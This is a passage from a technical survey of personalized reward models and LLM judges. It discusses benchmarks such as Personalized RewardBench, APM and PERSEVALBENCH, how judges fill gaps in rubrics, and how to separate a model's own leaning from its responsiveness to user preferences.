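The first three are judges and the others are trained reward models. Ma and colleagues take the highest score, 75.94 percent, as evidence that even the best models struggle with personalization. But in this test they withheld the user's profile from every model. A model that knew nothing about the user would be right half the time if the two answers differed only in how well they suited that user, so the scores are surprisingly high.

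Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what individual users want and what people generally want. Their example shows how large the overlap can be. A doctoral student who is bored with the project asks whether to tell the supervisor, and one of the listed aspects is communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation, while the rejected answer suggests moving the research towards newer interests. Most readers would prefer the chosen answer whoever had asked, because the rejected one never says whether to tell the supervisor.

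The human ratings point the same way. On a scale of 1 to 5, these were the average ratings across the three subject areas:

| Dimension | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94 to 4.99 | 4.55 to 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97 to 4.99 | 4.50 to 4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89 to 4.97 | 4.30 to 4.55 |
| Personal aspects | 4.84 to 4.93 | 1.44 to 1.49 |

Ma and colleagues emphasize that the last difference is by far the largest, and conclude that general quality doesn't separate the answers. However, a reward model that isn't given the list of aspects can't check an answer against it. It can still use the smaller differences in the other three rows, so favoring general quality can account for part of its score.

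The ratings may exaggerate those smaller differences. The same annotators rated all four dimensions, so the very low marks for the personal aspects could have lowered the marks for helpfulness through a halo effect. Since every answer has its own ratings, Ma and colleagues could check this by calculating accuracy only for the pairs with equal marks for relevance and helpfulness. If accuracy fell close to 50 percent, general quality would account for most of the current scores.

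Ma and colleagues tested whether writing style gave away the chosen answer. A simple classifier that saw only function words, such as "the" and "but", identified the chosen answer 61 to 65 percent of the time, and one that used features such as answer length and punctuation did about as well. They consider this low enough to rule out a stylistic shortcut, but it is well above chance and close to the scores of some reward models. However, the classifiers were trained on pairs from the benchmark, and the reward models were not. Paraphrasing all the answers also changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about two points. The reward models therefore probably respond more to content than to wording, though paraphrasing does not restore content missing from the original answers.

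Benchmark accuracy also only weakly predicts how useful a reward model will be. Ma and colleagues used the six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for reinforcement learning, and had a judge score the resulting answers on the users' aspects. The rank correlation with benchmark accuracy was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. These correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, neither is distinguishable from zero. InternLM2 1.8B came last on the benchmark and second in both practical tests.

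### Adding the profile, and turning it into criteria

In a separate test, Ma and colleagues gave the models a profile of the user's ten past posts most relevant to the question, and average accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to a mismatch with the training data, which for most reward models contains only prompts and answers. Past posts also don't state what the user wants now, so the model has to infer it.

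They then trained a separate planner model to read the question and the profile and list the aspects this user would probably want. When this list replaced the raw posts, accuracy returned to its earlier level and often rose above it. With the true list, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8 and 99.1 percent, so it could apply the criteria almost perfectly once it had them. This is a cleaner oracle comparison than the one in EVALUESTEER because the same model was tested with and without the criteria.

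The planner also reads the question, so the gain from using it may not come from the profile. A question about telling a supervisor already suggests that the answer should discuss the supervisor. Giving the planner another person's profile would test this. If accuracy stayed the same, the planner would be working out what makes a good answer in general.

Training a reward model to use a profile had mixed results. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned five kinds of personalized reward model on two sizes of Llama, each with and without a summary of the user. For the 8B model, adding the summary improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 7.4 points. For the 3B model, it helped in only 5 of 15. The 3B version of the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 69 to 71 percent without the summary, and adding it lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points. For two of the methods, the version without the summary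 still received some user context, so the comparison understates the effect of that context.

### A strong leaning or a weak understanding

An override and a failure to work out what the user wanted lower accuracy in the same way. Here are two invented reward models, each tested on equal numbers of users who want long and short answers:

| | Picks the long answer for users who want long ones | Picks the long answer for users who want short ones | Average accuracy |
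|---|---|---|---|
| Strong leaning | 95% | 75% | 60% |
| Weak understanding | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The first model is right for 95 percent of the users who want long answers and 25 percent of the others. The second is right for 60 percent of each group. Both models pick the long answer 20 percentage points more often when told the user wants it, and if the groups are equal in size, average accuracy measures only this difference. The leaning appears only in how often the model picks the long answer overall, which is 85 percent for the first model and 50 percent for the second.

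The two models need different remedies. If their choices follow Bradley-Terry probabilities, the formulas from the worked example give the first model a leaning of 2.0 logits and a responsiveness of 0.9, and the second a leaning of 0 and a responsiveness of 0.4. Removing the first model's leaning would raise its accuracy to about 72 percent for both groups. The second model has no leaning to remove, so the developer would have to state the preference more clearly or train the model to use it.

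The crossed design, which scores the same pair under opposite stated preferences, distinguishes a model's own leaning from a failure to use the preferences, as long as researchers report results for each preference separately. Ghate and colleagues have the data for this, but their accuracies for each style feature combine the users who want it with those who want its opposite. They do split the results by value group, and with full profiles the models were only about 1 to 2 points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones. If a secular leaning were the main reason for the low accuracy, the difference should be much larger. This suggests that the models mostly failed to use the values, although a firmer test would sort users by their answer to the survey item behind each pair. They have released their data, so others could run that test.

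If a reward model chooses the same answer under opposite preferences, it may be unable to infer the preference from a long profile, or its leaning may be too strong for any request to overcome. The developer can then repeat the test with an explicit request, such as "keep it short". If the choice changes with the request, the model had trouble inferring the preference from the profile. If it still doesn't change, the leaning may be too strong, or the model may be unable to detect the requested feature, as with answers that had to avoid the letter u.

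*Personalized RewardBench* has no users with opposite preferences, since each question comes from one person and the criteria always favor the answer with the higher average quality ratings. Ma and colleagues could test opposite preferences by presenting the listed aspects as things the user doesn't want. A responsive reward model should then prefer the answer labeled rejected, even if it is less helpful by general standards. Each pair where the model kept its original choice would be a possible override.

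In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) tested their reward model, which reads a set of example pairs, each marked with the preferred answer, before it scores a new pair. They ran it with the usual labels and then with all the labels reversed, so that the examples favored harmful or dishonest answers. As they added examples, the model followed the reversed preference more often, up to 89 percent of the time.

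Hong and colleagues also reversed only some of the labels, from none to all in steps of 10 percent, and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on pairs about moral dilemmas. The percentage of labels reversed and the percentage of pairs on which the model followed the reversed preference differed by an average of 9.9 points with eight examples and 7.6 points with 64. The step where half the labels are reversed is the most useful for measuring a leaning, because the examples then favor neither side and a model that still favors one is showing its own leaning. Hong and colleagues average the size of the differences over all the steps, so their figures don't show whether the model followed the reversed preference too often or too rarely.

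A preference that reverses every label may also be unusually easy to learn, because the model only has to detect that the examples contradict its usual standard. A user who wants shorter answers but the same warmth and accuracy reverses only one preference, so the model has to identify which feature the examples have in common.

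## Judges that fill gaps in the stated criteria

When a profile in the tests by Ghate and colleagues stated both a style and a set of values without ranking them, the models usually favored style. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) study how LLM judges fill similar gaps in a rubric, or list of criteria. They call it *silent value completion* when a judge names a winner the criteria don't determine, without stating the extra assumption it needed.

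### How a list of criteria can fail to name a winner

Suppose a user asks how to get to campus and wants an answer that is short and mentions the cost. Reply A mentions the cost but is long, and reply B is short but leaves the cost out. Let $w$ be the weight on cost and $1-w$ the weight on brevity. Reply A's lead over reply B is then

$$w \cdot 1 + (1-w)\cdot(-1) = 2w - 1$$

A leads by 0.4 if cost has a weight of 0.7, and B leads by 0.4 if cost has a weight of 0.3. The user gave no weights, so both weightings are consistent with the request, and the stated criteria don't determine which option is better.

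For any number of criteria, let $x$ be the list of differences between the replies, positive where A is better, and let $W$ be the set of weightings that the request allows. Pan and colleagues calculate the range of possible leads:

$$\left[\,\min_{w \in W} w \cdot x,\ \max_{w \in W} w \cdot x\,\right]$$

The stated criteria support a verdict for A only if the whole range is above zero, and for B only if the whole range is below zero. In the example, the range runs from −1 to +1, so they support neither. If the user adds that cost should count for 60 to 80 percent, the range becomes 0.2 to 0.6, and A wins even though the exact weight is still unknown. If the user instead says 40 to 70 percent, the range is −0.2 to 0.4, and there is still no winner.

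Pan and colleagues prove that, under this test, narrowing the allowed weights can settle more comparisons but never reverses a settled one, because the minimum over a smaller set can't be lower. They also prove that any rule that decides more comparisons must sometimes pick a winner that at least one allowed weighting doesn't favor.

If we know only that every criterion counts for something, the test reduces to the *Pareto rule*, under which a reply wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The test assumes that strengths can make up for weaknesses, so a user who would reject any answer over 100 words, however good, needs a different rule.

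The range also helps distinguish filling a gap from overriding the criteria. If A wins across the whole range and the judge picks B, the judge has overridden the criteria. If A wins in part of the range and B wins in another part, the judge fills a gap whichever it picks.

### Six judges and 1,345 conflicts

To test judges on such cases, Pan and colleagues generated simple tasks, such as arithmetic and unit conversion, with a pair of replies for each. A program could check the replies on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In 1,345 of the 4,200 pairs, each reply was better on at least one criterion. The rest were controls, of which 2,566 had a clear winner and 289 were exact ties.

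In the main test, the judges saw only which reply each criterion favored, so they couldn't misread the replies. The prompt told them to answer "underdetermined" in a conflict and forbade them to add weights or count criteria. Six open-weight models, with no reasoning before the verdict, got every control right but still named winners in many conflicts:

| Judge | Named a winner | Named the same reply after A and B swapped places |
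|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| OLMo Hybrid 7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |

About a quarter of the picks stayed the same after the swap. All 577 of these were for the reply that was better on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned this majority rule. Many of the other picks came from a tendency to choose whichever reply was labeled A.

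This test mostly measures whether a judge obeys an instruction to abstain, and few developers give that instruction. When Pan and colleagues asked which reply was better overall, with "tie" as an option, the six judges named a winner in 97 to 100 percent of the 849 conflicts. One fixed set of weights can't fully describe how each judge fills gaps. In a similar set of conflicts, the weighting that best fitted each judge's choices left 13 to 32 percent of those choices unexplained.

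### Reasoning models and explicit weights

Reasoning almost eliminated the rule-breaking. Three models judged every possible combination of results on the five criteria, with reasoning on and with it off. They named a winner in 21 percent of 9,720 conflict trials with reasoning off, and in two trials with it on.

Reasoning can't recover weights that the user never gave. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, read the full replies in 200 conflicts, where each reply led on at least one criterion, and judged each pair in both orders. It never picked a winner when the prompt told it to abstain in a conflict. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it picked one in 176 of 400 trials, although it could have answered "underdetermined". It picked a winner 5 percent of the time when each reply led on one criterion, 66 percent when one reply led on two criteria and the other on one, and 96 percent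 when the split was four to one.

Counting criteria is a fairly sensible default, and Pan and colleagues accept it if the judge's answer states that this is the method used. In 119 of the 176 cases, GPT-6.1-sol's answer did not state this. That figure may overstate the problem, because the prompt made explanations optional and 52 of the 119 answers had none. A more serious weakness of counting is that the result depends on how the list of criteria is written. Splitting "short" into "under 100 words" and "no repetition" counts brevity twice, even though the user's preference hasn't changed.

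To see what explicit weights add, Pan and colleagues left out the judges and used HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI systems on four criteria and named an overall winner. With no weights, the Pareto rule decided 78.0 percent of 30,425 comparisons. Requiring each criterion to count for between 20 and 40 percent raised this to 80.5 percent. In the added cases, three criteria favor one system and the fourth favors the other, but a criterion capped at 40 percent can't outweigh the other three. If safety may count for up to 55 percent, it can outweigh them, and 238 of the 756 added cases become undecided again.

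They then checked how often the person's own overall choice went against the criteria, and found that it did in 0.9 percent of the Pareto cases and 3.9 percent of the three-to-one cases. Their counts imply a rate of about 13 percent for two-to-one cases with the fourth criterion tied. Even the 20 to 40 percent limits leave those cases undecided. Yet a judge that just counted criteria would agree with people about 87 percent of the time in them, so high agreement with people is not evidence that the stated criteria supported a verdict.

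### When raters score the same criteria differently

The HUMAINE results use each person's own ratings of the criteria, but a judge usually has to produce those ratings itself. Pan and colleagues tested how much this matters with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare the same two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall. They applied the Pareto rule to the criterion ratings and checked the result against each person's overall choice. With the person's own ratings, the rule picked the wrong answer in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6 percent). With the average of the other three people's ratings, it was wrong in 780 (28.8 percent). Using one other person's ratings gave almost the same error rate as the average, so averaging did not cause the increase.

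The errors arise because people disagree about which answer is more helpful or truthful. Differences in how they weigh the criteria can't explain the errors, since the Pareto rule picks an answer only when no criterion favors the other one, and every positive weighting then gives the same winner. The figure of 0.6 percent probably looks better than it should, because someone who likes an answer overall may rate it higher on every criterion (the halo effect). Even so, a user profile with the right criteria and weights can fail if the judge applies "helpful" differently from the user.

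The evidence for personal weightings comes from a much smaller sample. In 23 MultiPref pairs, all four raters agreed on which answer each criterion favored, and some criteria favored one answer while others favored the other. Raters chose opposite overall winners in seven of these pairs. In four of the seven, the raters who disagreed had given identical ratings on every criterion, including how strong each preference was. This never happened in the 50 comparable pairs without a conflict between criteria. So people seem to weigh the same criteria differently, and no single weighting could have satisfied all the raters of those four pairs.

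Four reasoning judges also scored the 23 conflicting pairs under the explicit Pareto rule. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials, and the other three did so more often. None of them broke the rule, because whenever a judge named a winner, its own criterion scores showed no conflict. A judge's leaning can enter through its scores on each criterion, and a developer who checks only how the judge combines those scores would miss it.

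### Criteria that nobody stated

Judges also add criteria of their own. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, and in many of them the worse answer is longer or better formatted. For each prompt, experts who had not seen the answers wrote a short list of yes-or-no requirements. Five automatic methods also generated criteria. Depending on the method, 54 to 76 percent of these criteria matched nothing on the experts' lists, and only 26 to 54 percent of the experts' requirements were found. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better answer 58 percent of the time with its own criteria and 85 percent of the time with the experts' criteria.

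A generated criterion that matches none of the experts' criteria isn't necessarily bad. One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years and gave no interest rate. The experts required the answer to ask for the rate, but the generated criteria checked the arithmetic, so the answer that won was one that assumed a rate of 3 percent. Some users would be happy with an assumed rate. The experts were also filling a gap in what the user had said, though probably with more care.

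The judges made mistakes even with the experts' list. In one case, the list required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it but overrode the requirement and chose that answer for its better explanation. In another, both answers met every requirement, and the judge filled a gap in the list by choosing the one that fitted "healthy hydration practices", which wasn't on the list. The paper gives these cases as illustrations and doesn't report how common each kind of mistake is.

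*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) proposes having a language model compare the criteria two at a time and converting its answers into weights. A user could then see the weights and object to them, but they still come from the model.

### Trained reward models have to fill gaps

A trained reward model can't label a comparison "underdetermined". The closest it can come to abstaining is to score two answers nearly equally. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used MultiPref to test whether reward models do this. When the annotators agreed on a winner, a Skywork model based on Gemma assigned its higher-scored answer an average 84 percent chance of being preferred. When most annotators had called the pair a tie, the average was still 76 percent, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.2 logits.

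The same researchers read a sample of pairs on which annotators disagreed and recorded the likely reasons, often more than one per pair. Length was a reason in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample, and an unclear request was a reason in 20 percent. A reward model with its own leaning on length will therefore often decide the comparisons on which users differ.

A judge's additions to the criteria also affect the language model trained with it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical questions with the same criteria but five different judges. Its score on a medical benchmark rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Average answer length rose from 1,600 characters to between about 3,000 and 4,700 across the four judges for which they report it. The criteria were identical, so the judges caused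 these differences, but the experiment can't separate the effect of filling gaps in the criteria from the effect of misapplying them.

### Why the two kinds of case need separate estimates

A developer can count an override as an error without knowing anything else about the user, but whether gap-filling is a problem depends on what the user would have chosen. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object mainly that such choices look like neutral applications of the criteria, which hides the value judgment from the user. Agreement among several judges can make this worse, they add, by suggesting that only one reading was possible. They also accept that a model often has to settle on one reading to be useful.

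Combining the two kinds of case in one estimate can hide the difference entirely. Suppose a developer tests two reward models on 1,000 prompts, each with a long and a short answer. The user says nothing about length in 700 of the prompts and asks for a short answer in the other 300.

| | Picks long, length not mentioned | Picks long, short answer requested | Picks long overall |
|---|---|---|---|
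| Reward model C | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Reward model D | 66% | 66% | 66% |

Model C follows nearly every request for a short answer and strongly favors long answers when people don't make a request, while Model D ignores requests. The pooled figure is 66 percent for both, but it depends on the mix of prompts. If half of them asked for short answers, it would fall to 50 percent for C and stay at 66 for D. A length penalty large enough to stop D from overriding requests would, if applied to C, mostly change answers for people who had not asked for anything. If 90 percent of those people prefer the long answer, C's default doesn't need correcting.

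Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, show how to sort real data in this way. They took pairs of answers from two safety datasets and had GPT-4o decide which answer, if either, each of 21 principles favored. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In the rest, they agreed on a winner or favored neither answer. Where the principles agreed, trained reward models still preferred the other answer in 21 to 23 percent of pairs in one dataset and 13 to 18 percent in the other. The human annotators did so in 29 and 14 percent, respectively.

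The annotators hadn't been given the principles, so these rates don't measure overrides of anyone's request. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. A developer could sort pairs the same way using users' stated criteria instead of the principles, which would give two separate figures. Where the criteria agree, the developer can compare the reward model with the criteria. For the other pairs, the developer has to compare it with the choices of users who stated the same criteria, and those users may disagree.

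## Randomized preferences as a test that cancels the judge's leaning

Collecting choices from users with each set of criteria is slow and expensive, so developers often ask an LLM judge how well an answer suits a particular user. The judge's own leanings then enter the result. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, give a warning example. They told the language model Qwen 3.5 27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about anyone. A judge then rated how well the answers suited a persona that the model had never seen. These answers averaged 1.78, against 0.81 for plain answers from the same model. (The scale was supposed to run from 1 to 10, so some ratings must have fallen outside it.)

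Both averages are very low, so having the persona to check against protected the judge somewhat. Without one, the judge rated the answers that pretended familiarity 8.89 and the plain answers 1.90. It rated the familiar answers lower for overall quality, at 6.46 against 8.06, so it didn't simply mistake good writing for personalization. But general quality affected the ratings in another comparison. Plain answers from a much smaller Qwen model scored 16 to 30 percent lower for personalization than those from the large one, although neither model knew anything about the user.

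The Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark allows the judge to be biased but arranges the users' preferences so that the bias helps a system as often as it hurts. The benchmark tests systems that write answers, but the same reasoning applies to a reward model.

### A hidden table of preferences

The benchmark has ten user traits, such as verbose, enthusiastic and anxious, which describe how a person writes prompts. It also has ten principles, such as elaborate, persuasive and gentle, which describe the style of an answer. A random table links traits to principles. In the default version, it pairs each trait with one principle and randomly sets whether users with that trait like or dislike answers in that style. Enthusiastic users might like persuasive answers in one run and dislike gentle ones in the next.

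Each simulated user has one trait or its opposite. A language model rewrites two ordinary prompts in that user's style, and the rewritten prompts are the only history a system has for a test user. The system can learn what such users like only from the scores that 4,000 training users give its answers.

Write $a_i$ for the user's value on trait $i$ (+1, −1 or 0) and $C_{ji}$ for the table's entry linking that trait to principle $j$. The judge gives answer $y$ a score $J_j(y)$ from 1 to 10 for how strongly it follows principle $j$. The reward is

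$$r = \sum_{j,i} C_{ji}\, a_i\, J_j(y)$$

The judge rates only the style of the answer. Whether that style suits the user depends on the table, which the judge never sees.

### Why the judge's taste cancels

Suppose one user wants elaborate answers and another wants the opposite, so the score for "elaborate" counts as positive for the first and negative for the second. A system that ignores their preferences gives both the same long answer. If an accurate judge scores it 7, the rewards are +7 and −7. If a judge biased toward long answers scores it 9, the rewards are +9 and −9. The extra two points raise one reward and lower the other by the same amount, so the average is zero with either judge.

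Spohn and colleagues prove this for any judge. They assume that each entry of the table averages zero over the random draws, and that the draws are independent of the users' traits, the prompts and the answers. For an answer $y_0$ from a system that ignores the user's history,

$$E[r] = \sum_{j,i} E[C_{ji}\, a_i\, J_j(y_0)] = \sum_{j,i} E[C_{ji}]\; E[a_i\, J_j(y_0)] = 0$$

Independence lets us split each term into two factors, the first of which is zero. All of the judge's bias is in the second factor, so each term is zero however large the bias is. The second factor also covers a system that answers chatty prompts chattily, because its gains under some tables are offset by equal losses under others.

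A zero average doesn't guarantee a win rate of 50 percent. An entry that is +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise averages zero but is negative in three draws out of four. A system whose answers scored higher on that principle would then lose 75 percent of its comparisons. The researchers therefore prove the win-rate result under a stronger condition, that each user's preferences are exactly as likely as their reverse, with ties counting as half a win.

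The same calculation works for the reward model in the worked example. Its gaps between long and short answers, measured in the direction each group of users wanted, are +1.4 and −0.2. Their average is 0.6, which is the model's responsiveness, because the leaning of 0.8 cancels out.

### Routing, retrieval and learned prompts

Spohn and colleagues tested three ways of adapting answers to the user:

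- *Routing* trains a classifier to predict from the user's prompts which principle matters most to that user and in which direction. It then adds an instruction such as "be persuasive".
- *Retrieval* finds the three most similar training users and shows the language model either examples of answers they liked and disliked or a summary of their preferences.
- A *learned prompt* converts the user's history into an artificial token placed before the new prompt, and trains the language model to use it.

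The results are averages over ten random tables. The gain is the number of points by which answers moved in the user's preferred direction on the judge's scale.

| Method | Qwen 3.5 27B: wins to losses | Gain | Llama 3.1 8B: wins to losses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.04 | +0.02 | 1.01 | +0.01 |
| Retrieval with examples | 1.17 | +0.22 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| Retrieval with summaries | 1.16 | +0.26 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
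| Learned prompt | not tested | | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Routing | 1.79 | +1.11 | 1.40 | +0.65 |
| Routing given the true preference | 2.88 | +1.93 | 1.64 | +1.00 |

With Qwen, routing scored higher for 64 percent of the users whose two scores weren't tied. Routing's gain rose to 1.50 with four prompts per user instead of two, so a large part of the difficulty is inferring the preference from so little text. Retrieval helped only the stronger model. The learned prompt had no measurable effect, possibly because the text representation it starts from captures a prompt's topic better than its style.

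The first row is close to the theoretical values, as it should be. A judge that scored at random would also give zero, so this result is not evidence that the judge is accurate. The last row is better evidence that the judge can recognize style, since answers written to the correct instruction scored clearly higher.

The design somewhat favored routing, because routing's classifier chooses among the same ten principles that define the users' preferences, and the judge that supplied its training scores also graded the test. The ranking of methods still held when every trait affected all ten principles to varying degrees. Routing also lowered Qwen's accuracy, which the reward doesn't measure, from 93 to 79 percent on a test of age bias and from 81 to about 71 percent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The researchers call the side effects generally small, but a developer would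 probably not accept drops this large.

### The leaning that remains for each user

The proof covers only systems that ignore the user. Suppose a system now gives the first user a long answer and the second a short one, which an accurate judge would score 7 and 3 for "elaborate":

| Judge | Same long answer for both | Long for the first, short for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | (7 − 7)/2 = 0 | (7 − 3)/2 = 2 |
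| Adds 2 to every answer | (9 − 9)/2 = 0 | (9 − 5)/2 = 2 |
| Adds 2 to long answers only | (9 − 9)/2 = 0 | (9 − 3)/2 = 3 |

The third judge inflates the gain by half, although the baseline is still exactly zero. When choosing a judge, Spohn and colleagues checked that its scores for following a principle and for avoiding it added up to about 11. This check would detect a judge that scores everything high, but not one that exaggerates by giving a long answer 9 and 2 where 7 and 4 would be accurate.

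The method also doesn't measure the leaning, because the average is zero whether the judge adds two points or none. And the leaning cancels only across users with opposite preferences, so it would still fully affect the results if a developer used the same judge to choose answers for one person who wants short ones. Estimating the leaning would require keeping the two groups of users separate, as in the crossed design.

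Random preferences also differ from real ones. Anxious people may well prefer gentle answers, and an assistant that guessed this would often be right. Under the random table, the guess does not improve its score on average. This deliberately prevents a system from scoring well by relying on stereotypes, but it means that a high score shows an ability to learn arbitrary links between traits and preferences from thousands of users' feedback. Benchmarks that use real people's criteria keep the natural links but make them hard to separate from general quality.

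### Judges that reward visible personalization

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied how people react to personalized answers. They extracted facts about real users from the users' chatbot conversations, and five language models then answered new prompts using the facts that annotators had marked as relevant. Three paid annotators compared these answers with generic ones and rated 54.6 percent of the personalized answers no better.

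The annotators' ratings averaged 3.18 on a scale where 3 means no preference and 5 strongly favors the personalized answer. The same five models, acting as judges, averaged between 3.41 (Gemma 4 31B) and 4.02 (Llama 3.3 70B). Llama's ratings were the most inflated but also correlated most strongly with the annotators', at 0.38. As in the essay audit, correlation did not indicate the size of a judge's average error.

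Some judges seemed to reward an answer just for mentioning a fact about the user, even though an answer can open with "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continue exactly as it would for anyone else. Zhang and colleagues compared each judge's ratings of answers with and without such mentions. Several open-weight judges rated the answers with mentions higher. The annotators rated those answers only 0.03 points higher, while GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. Relative to the annotators, Claude therefore leans against visible personalization by about 0.4 points.

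Models that mentioned user facts more often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions more, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The reported p-value is 0.04, but with only five models, randomly shuffling the ranks produces a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 8 percent of the time. The pattern is plausible but should be tested on more models.

The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people instead judged answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on notes about the person, and the other came from the same model without them. The study also tested a trained reward model, Skywork's Llama-based one. On 291 pairs where the person had a strong preference, these were the shares choosing the answer that used the notes:

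| Who chose | Share choosing the answer that used the notes |
|---|---|
| The users themselves | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge, with the notes | 67.2% |
| Skywork reward model, with the notes | 81.1% |
| Skywork reward model, without the notes | 19.6% |

The reward model responds strongly to the notes, but mainly to whether they are in its input. An answer that uses the notes fits the prompt when they are included, but seems to make things up about the user when they are missing. The reward model did not predict individual choices well in either case. It was right 52.9 percent of the time with the notes and 58.8 percent without them, while always choosing the answer without notes would have been right 55 percent of the time.

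One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. According to the notes, this person was most productive around noon, and the personalized answer scheduled the main work for 12:00 to 2:00. The participant strongly preferred the other answer, which suggested two blocks of work and asked for the exact deadline. A reward model that checks only whether an answer uses the notes would wrongly favor the personalized answer.

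The researchers selected pairs in which the notes made a large difference, so these percentages don't describe everyday use. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side in only 74 percent of the cases where they had first expressed a strong preference. A model trained on the participants' judgments reached 72.8 percent accuracy. Its two largest weights were for extra headings and greater length, so even here the users' reactions to personalization were mixed with their reactions to style.

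*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between LLM judges and users, in interviews with 21 researchers who tried a personalized literature tool. LLM judges tried to predict these users' satisfaction but never beat a baseline that always guessed the most common rating. The users also noticed problems the earlier automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated their expertise.

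Other evidence is more favorable to LLM judges. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90 percent of cases about which answer was more personalized and useful, but the annotators were computer science students reading other people's profiles. Judges may be good at recognizing what looks personalized to an outsider and still be poor at predicting what the user wants.

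### Too little personalization and too much

Sign reversal makes sense for length or formality, where some people want more and others less, but not for a nut allergy. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges handle facts and firm requirements, using 403 artificial conversations, each with one appropriate answer and one containing a deliberate error. In one conversation, a mother looking for a gym says repeatedly that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy. The faulty answer recommends the gym's nutrition station without mentioning the allergy.

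Judges had to label each answer as right, as making too little use of what the user had said, or as making too much. Two graduate students did the same for 100 of the conversations. These are the percentages of each error they labeled correctly, and of appropriate answers they wrongly labeled as errors:

| | Too little (36 cases) | Too much (40 cases) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |
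| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

Each student caught 34 of the 36 cases of too little personalization, and the best judge in the public results caught 23. Those results leave out Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers also tested. Kimi caught more cases of too much personalization than the students did, but it also flagged about a quarter of the appropriate answers, so some of its lead may come from a general tendency to flag answers.

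Across the full benchmark, judges labeled 26.6 percent of the answers with too little personalization as having too much. A developer who acted on those labels would make the assistant personalize even less. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly. In a smaller test, removing those parts raised false alarms from 12 to 68 percent, while removing the same number of unrelated turns barely changed the rate. As in the Skywork result, judges mistook appropriate personalization for an error when they didn't have the context that justified it.

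Judges chose the appropriate answer 89 percent of the time when Liu and colleagues showed them both answers together. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, they ranked the appropriate one higher in only 63 percent of pairs. Nearly all the other pairs were ties, and only about 1 percent came out in the wrong order. A trained reward model also scores answers separately, but its continuous scores rarely tie, so it might do better than 63 percent on the same pairs.

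## Using a measured leaning in personalization

Knowing the size of a leaning does not settle what to do about it. In the worked example, the reward model had a leaning of 0.8 logits towards long answers and a responsiveness of 0.6, while users' own choices gave 0.1 and 1.1. A developer could bring either number into line with the users' choices, or both. Under the same Bradley-Terry probabilities as before, users would get these answers:

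| Change | Wants long, gets long | Wants short, gets short | Says nothing, gets long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 45% | 69% |
| Subtract the anchored leaning (0.7) | 67% | 62% | 52% |
| Raise responsiveness to 1.1 | 87% | 57% | 69% |
| Both | 77% | 73% | 52% |

Subtracting the measured leaning helps most for users who want short answers, but it also changes the answers given to users who never mentioned length. The change in the last column could be an improvement or a loss, depending on what those users would have chosen.

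### Subtracting the leaning

Subtracting a measured leaning suits a reward model that already responds to requests but has a leaning strong enough to override them. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects length and formatting biases after training, using a few hundred data points and no new annotations. The correction barely changes models without a bias. Later tests of this kind of correction were less favorable, since fitting a curve to length could turn a preference for attractive style into a preference against it. Removing one leaning can also bring out another in the language model trained with the corrected scores, as the length penalty did with stated confidence.

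A developer can subtract more precisely if the reward is a sum of named parts. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. A language model scores each answer on the criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. They estimated the starting weights for the 89 criteria that mattered in their tests from rankings that a language model made while following the constitution.

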